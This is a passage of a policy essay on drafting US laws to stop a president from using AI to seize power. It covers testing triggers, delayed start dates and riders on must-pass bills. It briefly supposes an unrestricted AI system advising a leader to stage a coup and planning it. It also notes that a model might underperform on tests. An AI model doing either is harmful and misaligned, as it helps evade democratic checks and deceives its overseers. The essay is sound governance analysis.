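Congress passed many of the main limits on presidents in response to abuses it had already discovered. In the years after Watergate, when voters had seen why such limits were needed, it restricted the president's power to withhold money, regulated national emergencies, created the foreign intelligence surveillance court and established inspectors general across the government. Vermeule's point about motivation suggests that a legislature may never act without a scandal.

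These reforms were possible because Nixon failed. Officials resigned rather than carry out his order, an FBI official talked to reporters, and a White House aide revealed that the president taped his conversations. When the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, he did. A leader who relies on AI may have no such officials, and if he succeeds, Congress may not be free to hold hearings afterwards.

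Governments have sometimes banned a practice before it became common. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed any there, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. In 2008 Congress banned employers and health insurers from discriminating on genetic grounds, while such cases were still rare. The bill passed 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House. Few people stood to gain from the practices these rules banned, yet the genetics law passed 13 years after the first bill was introduced, which is a discouraging precedent for AI.

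The objection is therefore a poor reason to wait, even if it correctly predicts when legislatures act. A drafter can have a text ready for when a smaller scandal breaks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public in February 2026, and Slotkin introduced her bill the next month.

### A determined ruler may ignore the law

James Madison dismissed written limits as a "parchment barrier" and put more trust in rival institutions that would defend their own powers. Trump has already ignored the requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing inspectors general. Before the November election, the White House was planning how to act without Congress, and an official told Reuters that senior staff were examining where Trump "could push the limits of his authority" (Sanders, 2026, *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*).

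But the same official said the staff were also working out how to defend those decisions in court. A government that prepares a legal defence still expects judges to matter. In Alaska, the administration tried to change the outcome of the Senate race through a lawsuit. The Justice Department asked a federal court to delay certification if the Republican incumbent lost, but a judge dismissed the case, according to Truthout's *Mary Peltola Wins Alaska Senate Race Despite Trump's Efforts to Halt Count*. The state certified the Democrat's victory on 23 November, Gooding (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*.

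Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect many would-be rulers to be opportunists. A leader might never consider a coup until an AI system with no restrictions told him that seizing power was the best way to reach his goals, and then planned it for him. If the law denies him such a system, he may never have the idea. They add that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, and that people who would lose from the removal may resist.

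This reply works well for a leader who drifts towards seizing power, and for officials and companies that still fear prosecution. It works poorly for a ruler who already commands enough loyal machines, so early limits have to prevent him from acquiring them.

### Duties that start when a system passes a test

Legislators may accept a strict rule more easily if it has no effect until AI becomes much more capable. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for military research, in which developers and outside auditors would test AI for dangerous skills and oversight would increase once those skills were strong enough. They also suggest tracking how good AI is at AI research, because that skill will probably come first and could then speed up progress on weapons. A trigger based on weapons design alone might therefore come too late.

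A trigger fails if the executive decides whether it has been met. American law has long barred most aid to a government after a military coup removes its elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether this was a coup, so the ban never took effect. An administration could just as easily decline to decide whether its AI was superhuman.

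Because of *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress can't safely give the decision to its own audit office either. A safer trigger is an event that no official has to declare, with a fixed date as a backup in case the event never happens.

> **Illustrative commencement clause**
>
> (1) This Act takes effect on the earliest of these dates:
>
> (a) 20 January 2029;
>
> (b) the day on which a developer or outside evaluator reports to both chambers of Congress that a system in federal use has passed the test in the schedule;
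>
> (c) the last day of any six-month period in which Congress has received no outside test results for the most capable system in federal use.
>
> (2) No one in the executive branch may delay or waive that date.

Paragraph (c) removes the benefit of pressing a developer to keep quiet. But an agency could still give testers a weaker copy of the model or hide a system altogether, and a model might perform worse in tests than in use.

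### A start date after the next presidential election

Paragraph (a) works like the 27th Amendment. If Congress passed the act in 2027, nobody could know which president it would bind first. The 22nd Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms, took a similar approach. Congress proposed it in 1947 with an exemption for the sitting president, Harry Truman, so its supporters did not have to take anything from him.

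The delay leaves the country unprotected until January 2029, and the capability could arrive before then. Paragraphs (b) and (c) shorten that gap, but they might bind Trump, so a drafter who needs his signature may have to drop them. A later Congress can also repeal a delayed law before it takes effect. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive health plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. The risk of repeal for an AI limit would be greatest after the 2028 election, when the winning party would know that the limit was about to bind its own president. Congress could reduce that risk by making agencies sign contracts and install the required logging before the start date, so that repeal would waste work already done.

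### Limits inside bills that have to pass

Congress has passed a defense policy act every year for more than six decades. It has overridden only one of Trump's vetoes, when he rejected one of these acts partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. A president has to accept or reject a bill as a whole, because the Supreme Court held in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) that he cannot cancel individual provisions after signing it.

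A ban on cruel treatment of prisoners passed in a similar way in 2005. Senator John McCain attached it to a defence spending bill, and the Senate backed it by 90–9 despite a veto threat. President George W. Bush signed the bill but said in a statement that he would interpret the ban consistently with his power to supervise the "unitary executive branch". A president could respond to an AI limit in the same way, so the limit should let people who are harmed go to court rather than rely on the president's interpretation.

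Negotiators also weaken or remove provisions, often in private, to get a large bill passed. The president can also demand something else in return for signing it. A funding bill could cover more agencies than a defense bill, but a shutdown over AI rules might turn voters against the rules.

### Limits that bind both parties

The Lawfare agenda calls for reforms under which a president's use of AI would "merit the trust of even their most strident opponents". A drafter can test a text by asking each party whether it would accept the other party's next president having the powers the text allows.

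The Electoral Count Reform Act met this test when Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of a year-end spending bill. Democrats wanted to prevent a repeat of the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Republicans knew that a Democratic vice-president, Kamala Harris, was due to preside over the next count, so they also had a reason to confirm that a vice-president cannot reject votes. Harris lost the 2024 election and presided over the count in January 2025.

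An AI limit is harder to balance because a rule that binds only the executive will first restrict the party that holds the presidency. A Republican could fairly ask why a ban on breaking into Congress's computers doesn't also stop congressional staff from breaking into the White House's. Democrats would lose little by adding that rule. But each side may keep asking for additions until the ban covers ordinary campaigning or opposition research, and neither party may then want to vote for it.
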